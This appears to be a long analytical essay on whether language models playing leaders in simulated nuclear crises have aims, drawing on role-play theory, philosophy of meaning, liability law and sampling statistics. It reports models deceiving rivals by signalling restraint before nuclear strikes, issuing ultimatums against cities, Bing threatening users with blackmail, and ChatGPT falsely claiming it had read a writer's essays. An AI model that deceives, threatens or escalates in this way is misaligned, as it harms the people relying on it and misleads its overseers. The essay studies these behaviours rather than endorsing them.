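*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) starts from the observation that people usually write for a purpose, and that a program can predict their text better if it infers what kind of person is writing. For example, someone who has read half an article arguing that rutabagas are sentient can guess a good deal about what else its author believes.

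Andreas illustrates the idea with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of propositions, a third believe a different set, and a third believe both sets, contradictions included. Each article has a single author and lists ten things that author believes. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles, without author labels. Of the articles the network then produced, 31 per cent were consistent with the first kind of author and 33 per cent with the second, while the rest fitted only the third. Partway through an article, a simple probe of the network's internal state could identify which kind of author it was imitating with 98 per cent accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for the first kind of author, it wrote as that kind of author 89 per cent of the time.

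The network as a whole does not represent the encyclopedia's world coherently, since the articles contradict one another. Within an article, though, it tracks an author and writes accordingly. Andreas argues that language models sometimes infer the beliefs, desires and intentions of human writers in the same way, though only approximately and in part, and that these inferred states shape the text that follows much as a real writer's intentions would.

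In September 2022, a writer using the pseudonym janus made a broader version of the argument in an essay called "Simulators". Janus argued that GPT is a simulator, and that the characters in its text are simulacra that exist only while it runs. The essay compares GPT to the laws of physics, which govern both a goal-directed animal and a rock without sharing the animal's goals. Janus distinguished GPT from the three kinds of AI that, as the blog Astral Codex Ten explains, people worried about future AI had expected: an agent that pursues a goal unaided, a genie that carries out orders, or an oracle that answers questions.

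*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes chatbots as playing characters. A chatbot's prompt describes a character, and the model continues the text as someone of that description might. Each exchange adds to the description, so the character can drift far from what the designers wanted. In this respect, the model is more like an improvising actor than one following a script. Its training text supplies stock characters such as the rejected lover and the AI that attacks humans to protect itself. Shanahan and his co-authors think this helps explain why Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users with blackmail and declared its love for them in early 2023. They deny that such outbursts reveal a schemer behind the characters. In their view, the simulator that produces the characters has no goals, "not even simulated versions".

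They treat deception the same way. A person who says something false may be honestly mistaken, lying, or making things up, and they hold that only making things up applies directly to a chatbot. Claude's plan to exploit its rival's expectation of restraint would then be one fictional leader deceiving another. *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) says the role-play framing lets people use anthropomorphic language "with a degree of impunity".

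Andreas thinks a model can contain a state that represents a writer's intention and influences what the model writes next, whereas Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether characters are represented inside the model. If Andreas's account holds for the models Payne tested, something that worked much like an aim may have produced their moves, even if that aim belonged to the character, Premier Beta.

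### Twenty questions and the hidden plan

Shanahan and colleagues use the game of twenty questions to show how a character can seem to have made a decision that nobody made. Suppose a person asks a chatbot to think of an object and learns, by asking yes-or-no questions, that it is made of metal, smaller than a shoe and often found in kitchens. The person gives up, and the chatbot says it was a spoon. The person then regenerates that reply, and this time the chatbot says it was a tin opener.

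Both objects fit all the answers, but a player who had thought of a spoon at the start would say "spoon" every time. Shanahan and colleagues conclude that the chatbot hadn't chosen an object at the start. It gave answers consistent with its earlier ones, each answer ruled out more objects, and the final reply picked one from those that remained. They think a chatbot's character works the same way. At any point, many characters fit what it has written so far, and it hasn't committed to any of them.

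The same could be true of a plan in a crisis game, such as GPT-5.2's apparent plan to hold back for 18 turns and attack on turn 19. Those 18 turns could have been played by a leader preparing a surprise attack, one who hated nuclear weapons until he became desperate, or one who couldn't make up his mind. On the role-play view, GPT-5.2 need not have been playing any one of them. If Payne had rerun turn 19 from the same record, GPT-5.2 might have played a different leader and explained the purpose of the earlier restraint just as fluently. Readers who know about the attack see preparation in the earlier turns, just as the guesser assumes the answer was a spoon all along.

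Shanahan and colleagues point out that the chatbot could get around this by writing "spoon" in notes the guesser can't see, then keeping its later answers consistent with them. According to Payne, the models had such notes within a turn, but their private rationales did not carry over to later turns, so a plan made on turn 10 to attack on turn 19 could not have survived in writing.

Even without a stored plan, the attack need not have been a matter of chance. If GPT-5.2 attacked every time it was given the same record, the model and the record would together have settled the move before the turn began. The twenty-questions argument depends on the answers varying, and Payne reports no repeated runs of a single turn that would show whether they do.

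### What Payne's prompts assigned

The leader profiles in Payne's appendices make the role-play view easier to check. Payne modelled the two states loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union between about 1958 and 1962. President Alpha is young, Harvard-educated and cautious, with a moderate tolerance for risk. He worries about looking weak and wants to avoid war. Premier Beta is "unpredictable, cunning, dramatic, pragmatic, ambitious", with a high tolerance for risk. Payne adds that Beta's behaviour keeps adversaries guessing but that he is ultimately calculating.

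Payne calls Gemini "The Madman", and compares its play to Richard Nixon's "madman theory", on which a leader gains by seeming irrational. But Premier Beta's biography already describes a calculating man who seems erratic. Several of the passages that Payne quotes as evidence of the models' strategic character repeat their briefings almost word for word:

| What the prompt supplied | What the model wrote |
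|---|---|
| Beta's decision style is "intuitive with bravado" | Gemini called its "intuitive with bravado" style a tool it used intentionally |
| Beta is "cunning" and "pragmatic" | Claude credited "my cunning and pragmatic nature" with knowing when to press an advantage |
| Beta cares about his "personal legacy" | Claude wrote that looking weak would "end my personal legacy" |
| Alpha's intelligence service rates Beta's risk tolerance "dangerously high" | GPT-5.2 attributed "dangerously high risk tolerance" to Gemini |

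Payne says that assessments like the last one "emerged organically", but GPT-5.2's output attributed its assessment to the rival's "leadership profile". One of the passages Payne uses to illustrate Gemini's preference for unpredictability came from Claude, which was playing Beta against a copy of itself. Payne acknowledges in a footnote to that passage that he had told the models Beta was unpredictable.

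Two of the most striking moves in the tournament also fit the profiles the models were given. Gemini addressed its threat to destroy population centres to State Alpha, so it was playing Beta, whose nuclear doctrine is listed as "massive retaliation threat". In the game where GPT-5.2 attacked on turn 19, Gemini called its opponent Alpha in its forecast, so GPT-5.2 was playing Alpha, whose doctrine is flexible response with escalation control. GPT-5.2 limited its strikes to military targets. Payne attributes this to its training, but it is also how President Alpha was supposed to fight.

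The prompts supplied much but not all of the madman style. By Payne's count, Gemini treated unpredictability as a strategy on 29 per cent of turns, Claude on 14 per cent and GPT-5.2 on none. Each model played Beta in several games, so Beta's briefing can't have been enough on its own to produce the strategy. The idea also appeared when models played the cautious Alpha. After an accidental escalation, Gemini planned to exploit the "madman" impression it had made on Beta. GPT-5.2 made a similar plan after an accident of its own, so its figure of zero must be rounded down or an undercount.

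Alpha (State A), the leader who wanted to avoid war, used nuclear-level actions more often than his bolder rival. The accident rule, which applies only to such actions, changed State A's moves on 34 turns and State B's on 12, a difference Payne attributes to this more frequent use. But Alpha was also the designated aggressor in every game, with more nuclear weapons than his rival and a smaller army. These parts of the role seem to have mattered more than his temperament. In one game, Claude justified a threat against cities by citing "my role as aggressor" and the scenario's statement that the opportunity might not return.

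Payne's design can't show how much each part contributed, because the cautious temperament always came with the aggressor's position and the larger nuclear arsenal. Other designers also give models characters to play. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes a project by the CIA and the investment firm In-Q-Tel in which people play war games alongside or against simulated personas. To find out what the model contributed in any such game, one has to start by reading the persona's description.

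### Where the character comes from

A profile of a few lines leaves most of a leader's behaviour unspecified, and the model fills in the rest from what it learned in training. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) argues that this is why models escalate. The best-known works on nuclear strategy are about threats, commitment and resolve, including those by Thomas Schelling and Herman Kahn. Much less has been written about how to keep an intense conventional war from turning nuclear, or how to stop a nuclear war after the first few strikes. A model that has learned from this literature will have seen many examples of leaders explaining why they must escalate, but few of leaders explaining how they backed down.

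Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University and her team also suspect the training data. According to The Decoder, she said that in their war games "the AI is always playing Curtis LeMay", an American general known for his aggressive views on nuclear weapons. She added that nobody really knows why.

This hypothesis fits some of Payne's results well. No model ever chose a concession. After accidental escalations, the harness prompted the models to consider telling their rivals, but none said that the move had been unintended. Models trained on a lot of writing about resolve and little about backing down could behave in both these ways. But the hypothesis explains less well why the models differed. The three companies presumably trained their models on many of the same famous books, yet GPT-5.2 was far more restrained than the others when it had no deadline. The literature also contains arguments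 for restraint. In a game against Gemini, Claude described a "classic security dilemma spiral", in which each side mistakes the other's defensive preparations for an attack, and then de-escalated. The security dilemma comes from this same literature, and Panda and Reddie name the idea's best-known theorist, Robert Jervis, among the writers who explore threat and resolve.

A model may also repeat a story without giving its character any reason to act. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a set of Napoleonic war games in which France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. League and Dawson call this reciting rather than reasoning. An emperor with Napoleon's ambitions would invade if he thought he could win, and would reconsider if he had already lost his army. France invaded either way, so its behaviour is poor evidence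 that even the character had an aim.

Payne's models weren't reciting in this sense. The Cold War crises on which he based his states ended without nuclear use, as he points out, while almost all of his games included it. The models could have been repeating a strategist's scenario or a thriller, but a fixed story doesn't easily explain why GPT-5.2 held back in games without a deadline and attacked in games with one. League and Dawson propose testing for recitation by starting a game from the exact historical record and gradually changing it until the model stops following history. They suspect that the objectives games set, rather than training data, are the main cause of escalation.

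### Styles that outlast a role

Payne reports that each model kept its own style whichever leader it played, which suggests that the role did not supply all the aims. He doesn't publish separate results for each leader, but his data is online, so someone else could calculate them.

An older study suggests that descriptions of character may once have had very little effect on models. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, compared language models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. It found considerable agreement but also significant differences. In Payne's summary, the models were more aggressive than the experts, reacted strongly to how the scenario was framed, and could not model meaningful differences between opponents. A model that can't distinguish between opponents may also be little affected by a description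 of its own character. But the study tested models from 2024 or earlier, and the finding concerns opponents rather than a model's own character. The models Payne tested two years later quoted their own profiles, so they had clearly processed them.

A defender of the role-play view can attribute a model's persistent style to a second role underneath the first. Shanahan and colleagues note that companies give their chatbots a friendly, helpful persona through both prompts and further training. On this account, Payne watched OpenAI's assistant play President Alpha, and the assistant's own manner affected how it played the part. This would also explain the styles that Payne and Alloui-Cros found in the prisoner's dilemma.

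But this defence gives up much of the original argument. Shanahan and colleagues were writing about models before the training that instils a persona. Andreas denied that a model as a whole has beliefs because people with incompatible beliefs had written its training text. If he had trained his encyclopedia network further, until it wrote only as the first kind of author, its articles would no longer contradict one another and his reason would no longer apply. Developers do something similar when they train a model to behave as one character in every conversation. If that character's preferences guide how the model plays every role, it makes little difference whether we call them the model's own.

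Payne's evidence does not establish that the models' characters were this stable. For example, GPT-5.2's preference for restraint mostly disappeared when there was a deadline. The role-play view is more convincing for the parts of a model's conduct that change with the prompt, such as Gemini's talk of bravado, than for whatever stays the same across roles.

### When the role comes with real tools

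Shanahan and colleagues raise a difficulty for their own view. They write that once a chatbot can affect the world through its users or tools such as email, the distinction between playing someone who acts for himself and actually acting for oneself "starts to look a little moot". In Payne's games, a program responded to an order to attack by adjusting some numbers. If the same program controlled missiles, the order would kill people whether the aim behind it belonged to GPT-5.2 or to President Alpha.

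Role play by a model is less safe than the comparison with actors suggests. If someone swapped the blunt knife of an actor playing a murderer for a sharp one, the actor would stop, because he himself doesn't want to hurt anyone. According to Shanahan and colleagues, the model has no wishes apart from those of its characters. If they are right, there is nobody behind the character to notice that the harm is real, and any reluctance would have to come from the character or from the persona that training had instilled.

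Whether the aim belongs to the role or the model still matters to anyone who wants to change the model's behaviour. If the belligerence belongs to Premier Beta, a different profile should reduce it, but a rival could bring it back by inserting text into the conversation, since later text can override the assigned role. If the belligerence belongs to the model, a new profile will mostly change the wording. Researchers could test this by swapping the temperaments of President Alpha and Premier Beta while keeping each leader's position, forces and objectives the same. If the model was only playing the leader described, its moves would change as well as its language. If only the language changed, a government that rewrote the profile to make its adviser more cautious might get the same recommendations in calmer words.

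## The case that models have no intentions, or need none to be assessed

According to the arguments about strategic aims and role play, either the model or the character it plays has an aim. Some philosophers deny that either does. On their view, nobody made a threat when Gemini told its rival to cease all operations or lose its cities. Other writers, mostly lawyers and wargame designers, think people can judge a model by the risks it creates, or predict what it will do, without settling whether it intends anything. One can accept either position and reject the other.

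### What a threat requires of a speaker

In 1957 the philosopher Paul Grice gave an influential account of what it takes for a speaker to mean something. Leighton's *Do LLMs Speak?* sets out the three intentions it requires. The speaker must intend the audience to form a belief or respond in some way, to recognise that intention, and to respond partly because they recognise it. Someone who shouts "Fire!" to clear a theatre has all three intentions, but someone who shouts it because of a nervous tic means nothing by it, even if the theatre clears just as quickly.

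Threats fit this account well. A general who leaves his invasion plans on a train may frighten a neighbouring country into withdrawing its troops, but he hasn't threatened it. To do that, he has to want the neighbour to withdraw, want it to realise that he wants this, and rely on that realisation to move it. So a sceptic can argue as follows:

1. A speaker threatens someone only by intending to be understood and to affect the hearer by being understood.
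2. Language models have no such communicative intentions.
3. Therefore, a language model that writes an ultimatum has not threatened anyone.

A more general version of the argument concludes that models lack linguistic competence altogether. Its defenders include Montemayor, who wrote about the language model GPT-3 in 2021. Cappelen and Dever also accept that speech requires intention, but they start from the premise that a model has said something and conclude that it has intentions.

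Even if the argument succeeds, it covers only what models say. GPT-5.2's attack on turn 19 was a move, and a move can have a goal without being meant to communicate anything. A wolf stalking a deer has a goal, though it doesn't want the deer to understand it. Leighton warns against inferring that models lack goals and plans from the claim that they lack Grice's communicative intentions. Denying that GPT-5.2 intended its attack requires a broader argument.

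### Reasons for denying models intentions

One such argument relies on the difference between making an error and deliberately doing wrong. A police officer can misread a number plate or write down the wrong number on purpose, but a speed camera can only misread it. On this view, a language model is like the camera, because its makers give it a purpose and it either serves that purpose or malfunctions. Living things, even bacteria, differ because they work to keep themselves alive, a goal nobody assigned them.

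Payne's records somewhat weaken the comparison with the camera. In one reply, Claude signalled conventional action, ordered a major nuclear escalation and wrote that its rival would expect restraint. That was not a malfunction, as a reply that names no legal move plainly is. A defender of the argument can answer that the goal of winning still came from the scenario. A soldier who adopts an order as his own aim already has other goals, such as staying alive, that give him reasons to do so. The defender has to claim that a model has no such underlying goals, and that an agent can't make an assigned goal its own without them.

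*LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026) draws on the computer scientist Judea Pearl to argue that language models can't learn or understand causal relations. The paper treats theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and wishes to others, as a theory of causes. To expect a threat to work, for example, one has to grasp that it will change what the hearer believes, and that the new belief will change what the hearer does. On this view, models that can't understand causal relations lack theory of mind and so can't perform speech acts.

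Models do fairly well on tests of theory of mind, which the paper attributes to a different mechanism from the one humans use. The same explanation would have to cover Claude's remark that its rival could not know an escalation had been accidental. But a different mechanism might still serve the same function, so the argument depends on the claim that models can't learn about causes from their training, which experiments could show to be false.

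### The argument that a model's words mean nothing

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) makes a bolder argument. It holds that words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that language models can't plausibly have these intentions, so their outputs have no meaning. Gemini's ultimatum would then fail to be a threat for a more basic reason, since it would not be about nuclear weapons.

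Hattiangadi and Schoubye start their case for needing intentions with an example of ambiguity. Sita sees a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying mammal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is, so her hearers naturally take her to be talking about the equipment. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still say that she said something false. If so, what she had in mind helps determine what she said.

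Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point to all words. They argue that marks and sounds have meaning only when a speaker uses them according to the conventions of a particular language. "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and footwear in Canadian English. The speaker need not think about any of this. They hold that an implicit intention is enough, which they describe as a connection between an internal representation and behaviour.

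They give several reasons to think that models lack even implicit intentions. The software turns "bat" into the same numbers whichever meaning the writer had in mind. The network has no information about whether those numbers stand for words, amino acids or the brain activity of a fish, and it is trained only to predict tokens. A person giving directions may choose between several wordings that all express the same thought, but the possible next tokens in a model's sentence have no such thought in common. After "We should answer with a nuclear", for example, a random draw between "signal" and "strike" decides which move the sentence recommends.

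The point about "bat" is weaker than it looks, because the network starts with the same numbers for the word each time but then mixes in information from the surrounding words. Vaswani and colleagues, who introduced this kind of network in 2017, reported that one part of theirs apparently matched pronouns to what they referred to. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that a speaker's intention is often needed to settle what a pronoun refers to. The network trained on Othello moves likewise learned only from strings of symbols, yet it came to represent the board.

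Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply in advance that any set of numbers inside a model has many possible interpretations. But someone could say the same about the activity of Sita's neurons, so they need to explain what makes her internal states be about bats, and why nothing similar is true of a model. Their standard for an implicit intention is also quite low. A state inside GPT-5.2 would come close to meeting it if that state represented the territory the model had lost and helped to produce its order to attack.

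### Simpler intentions and public meanings

Another way to resist the sceptics is to require less of a communicative intention than Grice did. Leighton gives the example of a two-year-old who says "want" and points at a cookie. She communicates, though she is too young to intend that anyone recognise her intention. If a communicative intention can be as simple as hers, sceptics would need to show that models lack this simple kind as well as Grice's more elaborate one.

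This reply works less well for threats than for requests. Leighton accepts that Grice's account suits strategic deception and other speech that depends on managing an audience, and a nuclear ultimatum is one example. Still, a small child who says "I'll tell Mum" has threatened her brother, and it would be strange to call it a threat only after checking whether she intended him to recognise her intention.

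Leighton also mentions priests and judges, whose words have their effect partly because of the office they hold. An ambassador who reads out an ultimatum while privately hoping it will be ignored has still delivered it, and the threat is his government's. If a government sent its ultimatums through a language model, the threat would also be the government's. But this doesn't apply to Payne's games, because nobody at King's College London wanted State Alpha to cease operations, so there was no human intention for Gemini to pass on.

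Other philosophers reject the claim that meaning depends on the speaker's intentions. Semantic externalists hold that facts outside a speaker's mind determine what the speaker's words refer to. Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss an example adapted from the externalists Mandelkern and Linzen. Lucy, who has never heard of Peano, reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats it. Her only belief about him is false, since it was Gödel who proved incompleteness. Yet she has said something about Peano, because she got the name from people who use it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model trained on people's writing gets its words in the same way.

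Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with the philosopher Saul Kripke's point that a speaker who borrows a name has to intend to keep its reference. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer referring to the emperor. But this example shows only that a new intention can break the link with the emperor, not that keeping the link takes an intention. Steffen Koch argues that a model's design keeps the link instead, since a model can't decide to use a name for something new.

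Not all philosophers who think models' words have meaning accept Koch's explanation. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that chains of human communication connect a model's names to what they refer to, but holds that the model's outputs can still have a derivative meaning and be true or false. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* argues that people have been applying theories of how thoughts get their content, when they should use theories of how words get theirs, so a model might produce meaningful words even if it fails every test for having thoughts.

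In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) call meaning "a low bar". In their view, "Madrid is the capital of Spain" has its ordinary meaning when Claude produces it, even if Claude has no mind or intentions. They leave aside the harder question of whether Claude itself means that Madrid is the capital. They also point out that people rely on the ordinary meaning when they criticise chatbots. ChatGPT told the writer Amanda Guinzburg that it had read every word of her essays, and quoted lines that weren't in them. Her complaint makes sense only if ChatGPT's words had their ordinary meaning and were false.

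This seems right about Gemini's ultimatum too. The ultimatum means that an attack on population centres will follow unless the rival stops, and that claim can be true or false whether or not Gemini meant it. But this does not weaken the original argument that a threat requires a speaker who means to affect the hearer, because a sentence can be meaningful without such a speaker.

### Threatening words without a threat

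Even if the sceptics are right and Gemini threatened nobody, the words "we will launch" could still influence an adversary. Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like an English sentence. A passer-by will read it anyway, in effect pretending that a competent speaker wrote it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call what the reader supplies "ersatz meaning", and say that we supply it for chatbots too, often to our benefit, because we learn true things that way. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, compare the impression of a mind behind fluent text to seeing faces in clouds. They add that knowing a machine produced the text may not be enough to stop people responding as if it had a mind.

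An adversary also has a better reason to take the words seriously. In Payne's games, the same model produced both the signal and the action, and the two matched half the time or more. That record makes the signal some evidence of what the model will do, just as a falling barometer is evidence of rain. If an ant happened to trace "we will launch", the words would be no evidence of a launch.

However, a barometer can't make a commitment. When a leader threatens to attack unless a rival withdraws, the leader also implies that withdrawing will prevent the attack. A leader who attacks after the rival withdraws has broken their word. If nobody made the threat, nobody gave that assurance, and the rival has less reason to comply.

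The same problem arises with more ordinary messages. Cousens, in *Large Language Models in Large Language Games*, asks whether someone who receives an emailed promise, order or job offer has really been given one, now that a machine may have written the email. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that treating the chatbot as somebody's proxy doesn't settle who is responsible for such commitments. Responsibility seems to fall on the chatbot itself. The paper concludes that either chatbots don't really speak or people need a broader notion of responsibility.

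### Judging an agent by its risks

Courts often have to judge people whose intentions they can't discover, and corporations that may not have any. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose treating AI programs the same way. They believe current programs don't have intentions as humans do, and they worry that people could escape liability by using a program wherever the law requires proof of intention.

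They say the law can either presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or ignore intention and judge its conduct by an objective standard, such as reasonable care. In both cases, the people and companies that design, train, host or use the program are responsible. Nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with a program.

Ayres and Balkin discuss *Counterman v. Colorado*, in which the US Supreme Court held that the state can't convict someone of making online threats without showing that the person understood they were putting others in fear. The Court worried that without this requirement, the law would deter people from lawful speech. Ayres and Balkin reply that a program has no liberty to protect and can't be silenced by fear of prosecution. The companies behind it can be deterred, though, and might make their models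 refuse harmless requests. Ayres and Balkin would require companies to reduce the risk to a reasonable extent, but not to eliminate it.

Their examples concern defamation and copyright. If a chatbot invents crimes and attributes them to a real person, they compare it to a badly designed product rather than a reckless journalist, and ask whether its makers took reasonable care in choosing training data, testing the model and filtering its output. One could ask the same about a model that advises a government to use nuclear weapons, and the answer wouldn't depend on whether the advice is attributed to the model, to a character or to no one.

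But ascribing an intention to a model is not evidence that it has one. Bratman's Strategic Bomber foresees the children's deaths without intending them, yet a court following Ayres and Balkin's presumption would treat him the same way as Terror Bomber, who does intend them. That may be reasonable for deciding liability, but it doesn't show whether a model would have avoided a war if it had found another way to win.

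Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, pay more attention to what the system itself does. They propose factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose, without making the system a legal person. They draw on experiments in which agents persisted in their goals and developed strategies. If courts adopted these factors, evidence about whether a model's aims are stable would matter again.

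### Predicting an agent without assuming a mind

A court can assign blame only after the damage is done, but a government would want to know what a model is likely to do before trusting it in a crisis. League and Dawson argue that researchers can find out by matching the situations they give a model to its probable responses. They take no position on whether models have minds, and say that "we do not need a mind at home" to benefit from better predictions. A state that knew which model its rival was using, and for which problems, might also predict that rival better.

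A crisis, however, may not resemble anything researchers have tested, as League and Dawson acknowledge. They say that people can predict what a model will do in a new situation only from how it behaved in similar ones, which is also how people predict one another. But it isn't always obvious which situations are similar. They cite a study in *Nature* by Hannah Waight and colleagues, which found that models gave answers more favourable to a government when prompted in the language of a country with tight control of the press. A model may therefore respond differently to two briefings that seem equivalent to a human reader.

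Payne's results show how a record of past moves can mislead. Someone who had seen only GPT-5.2's games without a deadline would not have expected it to escalate as far as it did in games with one. Someone who thought it was trying to avoid defeat could have foreseen the danger, but someone who thought it wanted above all to avoid escalation would have been as surprised as the person with only the record. A hypothesis about a model's aims can help predict what it will do in new situations, but it can also be wrong, and people have only past cases to test it against.

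League and Dawson could use such hypotheses and remain neutral about minds, since Dennett's intentional stance requires only that treating the model as having aims makes it easier to predict. Hypotheses that don't mention aims can also predict behavior in new situations. Suppose that on the last turn of a game, a mediator offers a ceasefire that would freeze the front line, an offer no model has faced before. A model trying to avoid defeat should accept if it holds more territory and refuse if it holds less. A model trying to avoid escalation should accept in both cases, and one that simply escalates whenever a deadline is near should refuse in both.

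## Whether one sampled move shows what a model would do

A language-model agent that receives the same ceasefire offer twice may accept it once and refuse it once, because its software draws each token at random. One acceptance shows that the agent could accept the offer, but not how often it would. The same is true of a nuclear strike. GPT-5.2's attack on turn 19 was sampled only once, so nobody can tell from the log whether it would have attacked in nearly every replay of that turn or in one out of thirty.

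### How temperature sets the odds

At each step, the model gives every possible next token a score, and the software converts the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$, $s_i$ is its score, $T$ is the temperature and $e$ is about 2.718. Dividing by the sum over all tokens makes the probabilities add up to 1. At a given temperature, the relative probabilities of two tokens depend only on the gap between their scores. At a temperature of 1, a token that scores one point more than another is 2.7 times as likely, and at 0.5 it is 7.4 times as likely. Lowering the temperature towards zero gives the top-scoring token nearly all the probability, and raising it makes the tokens more equally likely.

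Suppose a model answers with a single word, and scores "blockade" at 2, "posturing" at 1 and "strike" at −1 (the scores are invented). The odds then depend on the temperature:

| | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade | 87.9% | 70.5% | 60.7% |
| Posturing | 11.9% | 25.9% | 31.1% |
| Strike | 0.2% | 3.5% | 8.2% |
| At least one strike in 20 turns | 4% | 51% | 82% |

The model's scores are the same in every column. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1.5 makes a strike about 38 times as likely without changing anything the model has learned or read. A strike rate therefore describes a model at a particular temperature.

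The last row shows that a long game gives an unlikely move many chances to occur. At a temperature of 1, the chance of getting through 20 turns without a strike is 0.965 to the power of 20, or about 49 per cent. So a model that ranks a strike last on every turn is still slightly more likely than not to launch one during the game. This calculation assumes that the scores stay the same and that the draws are independent, which isn't true of real games, where a provocative move on turn 3 changes the prompt on turn 4.

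This affects how to read figures that count games rather than moves. In 95 per cent of Payne's games, at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use. The games averaged about 16 turns, or about 31 moves between the two players. If every move had the same 9 per cent chance of reaching that level, about 95 per cent of games of that length would include at least one such move. The models didn't play at a constant rate, but the 95 per cent figure alone doesn't show that.

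### Why a chance move reads as a plan

Real agents write a lot before they move. Payne's models wrote an average of nearly 1,200 words per move, so chance could affect the result at many points before the model named an action.

Suppose that in 5 per cent of runs a model happens to begin its assessment with "Time is against us". Of those runs, 70 per cent end in a strike, and no other runs do. The overall strike rate is again 3.5 per cent, but every strike now comes with a rationale about time running out, and a strike was likely given that rationale. Someone reading the log of one strike sees a leader who noticed a deadline, thought about it and acted, but not the 95 runs in 100 that began some other way.

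The reader is right that the strike followed from the reasoning, but the model came to that reasoning by chance. A researcher who reran the model from just after its opening sentence would get a strike 70 times in 100, while one who reran it from the start of the turn would get a strike three or four times in 100. These rates measure different things, so anyone who quotes one has to say where the reruns began. Researchers also use reruns for a separate problem, which is finding out which sentences in a rationale affect the move.

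The same thing happens when the move comes before the explanation. Once the software has drawn "strike", that word is part of the text the model is continuing, and a well-trained model will continue it with reasons for striking. If the software had drawn "blockade", the model would have given reasons for a blockade. In either order, the text is coherent because each part is conditioned on what came before, so coherence can't show whether the move was typical.

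But variation between runs doesn't rule out a plan either. Vera (2026), in *Intention Collapse*, distinguishes the choice of each token from a "plan state" that may form before the first word and constrain everything after it. A single plan could then be worded in many ways. Vera tried to measure how settled a small model was by how evenly it spread its probability over the next token. On 200 school mathematics problems, this uncertainty fell from 1.42 bits to 0.37 when the model reasoned step by step, and its accuracy rose from 5.5 to 53 per cent. But the measure did little to predict which problems the model would get right. The next word can be certain before the model has settled on an answer, or uncertain only because two words lead to the same answer.

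### Why temperature zero is not enough

The same prompt can produce different texts even when researchers set the temperature to zero, which makes the software take the top-scoring token every time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why.

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. If a computer starts with 10²⁰, adds 0.1 and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but if it subtracts before adding, it gets 0.1. Providers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The number of other people using the service can therefore change a model's token scores very slightly, which can be enough to reverse the order of two tokens that are almost tied.

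Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". After the engineers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 texts were the same.

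*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports similar effects from changing the batch size or the number or version of processors. These effects are especially large in models that reason at length, where a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of thought. Because server load can change the batch size, it could in principle affect whether a simulated leader goes to war.

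Even if runs at temperature zero repeat perfectly, they show only the model's most probable choice at each step. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model starts with a restrained assessment in 60 per cent of runs and an alarmed one in 40 per cent, and that it always strikes after an alarmed assessment but never after a restrained one. At temperature zero, it always gives the restrained assessment and never strikes. A tester who relied on that setting would certify the model as safe, even though it strikes in 40 per cent of runs at temperature 1.

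### The same crisis ten times over

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran each simulated crisis ten times per model. Developers have since replaced those models, so the results are now mainly of historical interest as a measure of how prone models are to escalate. But they still show how much one run can differ from the next.

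Each simulation had eight fictional nations, all controlled by copies of the same model. Over 14 turns, each nation sent messages and chose from 27 actions, from trade agreements and disarmament to a full nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, which began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no incident. The sampling temperature was 1, except for Llama-2-Chat, which ran at 0.5. Before choosing its actions, each nation wrote up to 250 words of private reasoning.

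Rivera and colleagues scored each action by severity, from −2 for de-escalation to 28 for violence and 60 for nuclear use, and averaged the nations' totals on each turn. In the scenario with no incident, GPT-3.5's average rose from 10.15 on the first turn to 26.02 on the last. (They call this a 256 per cent rise, but it is a rise to 256 per cent of the starting value.) GPT-4's average rose from 4.85 to 10.80 by turn 8, then fell back to 5.75 by the end. Some of these averages are quite uncertain because they come from ten runs. For GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the further training that makes models follow instructions and avoid harm, the final score after a cyberattack was 31.32, give or take 11.85.

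Individual runs were much more erratic than the averages. In several runs of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the escalation score rose by more than 50 per cent in one turn, and the researchers found no reliable way to predict when this would happen. One nation can cause such a jump. A single violent action adds 28 points to that nation's total and 3.5 to the average of all eight, which is a 70 per cent rise if the average was 5. Other nations may react on the next turn, so one unusual sampled move can change the rest of a game.

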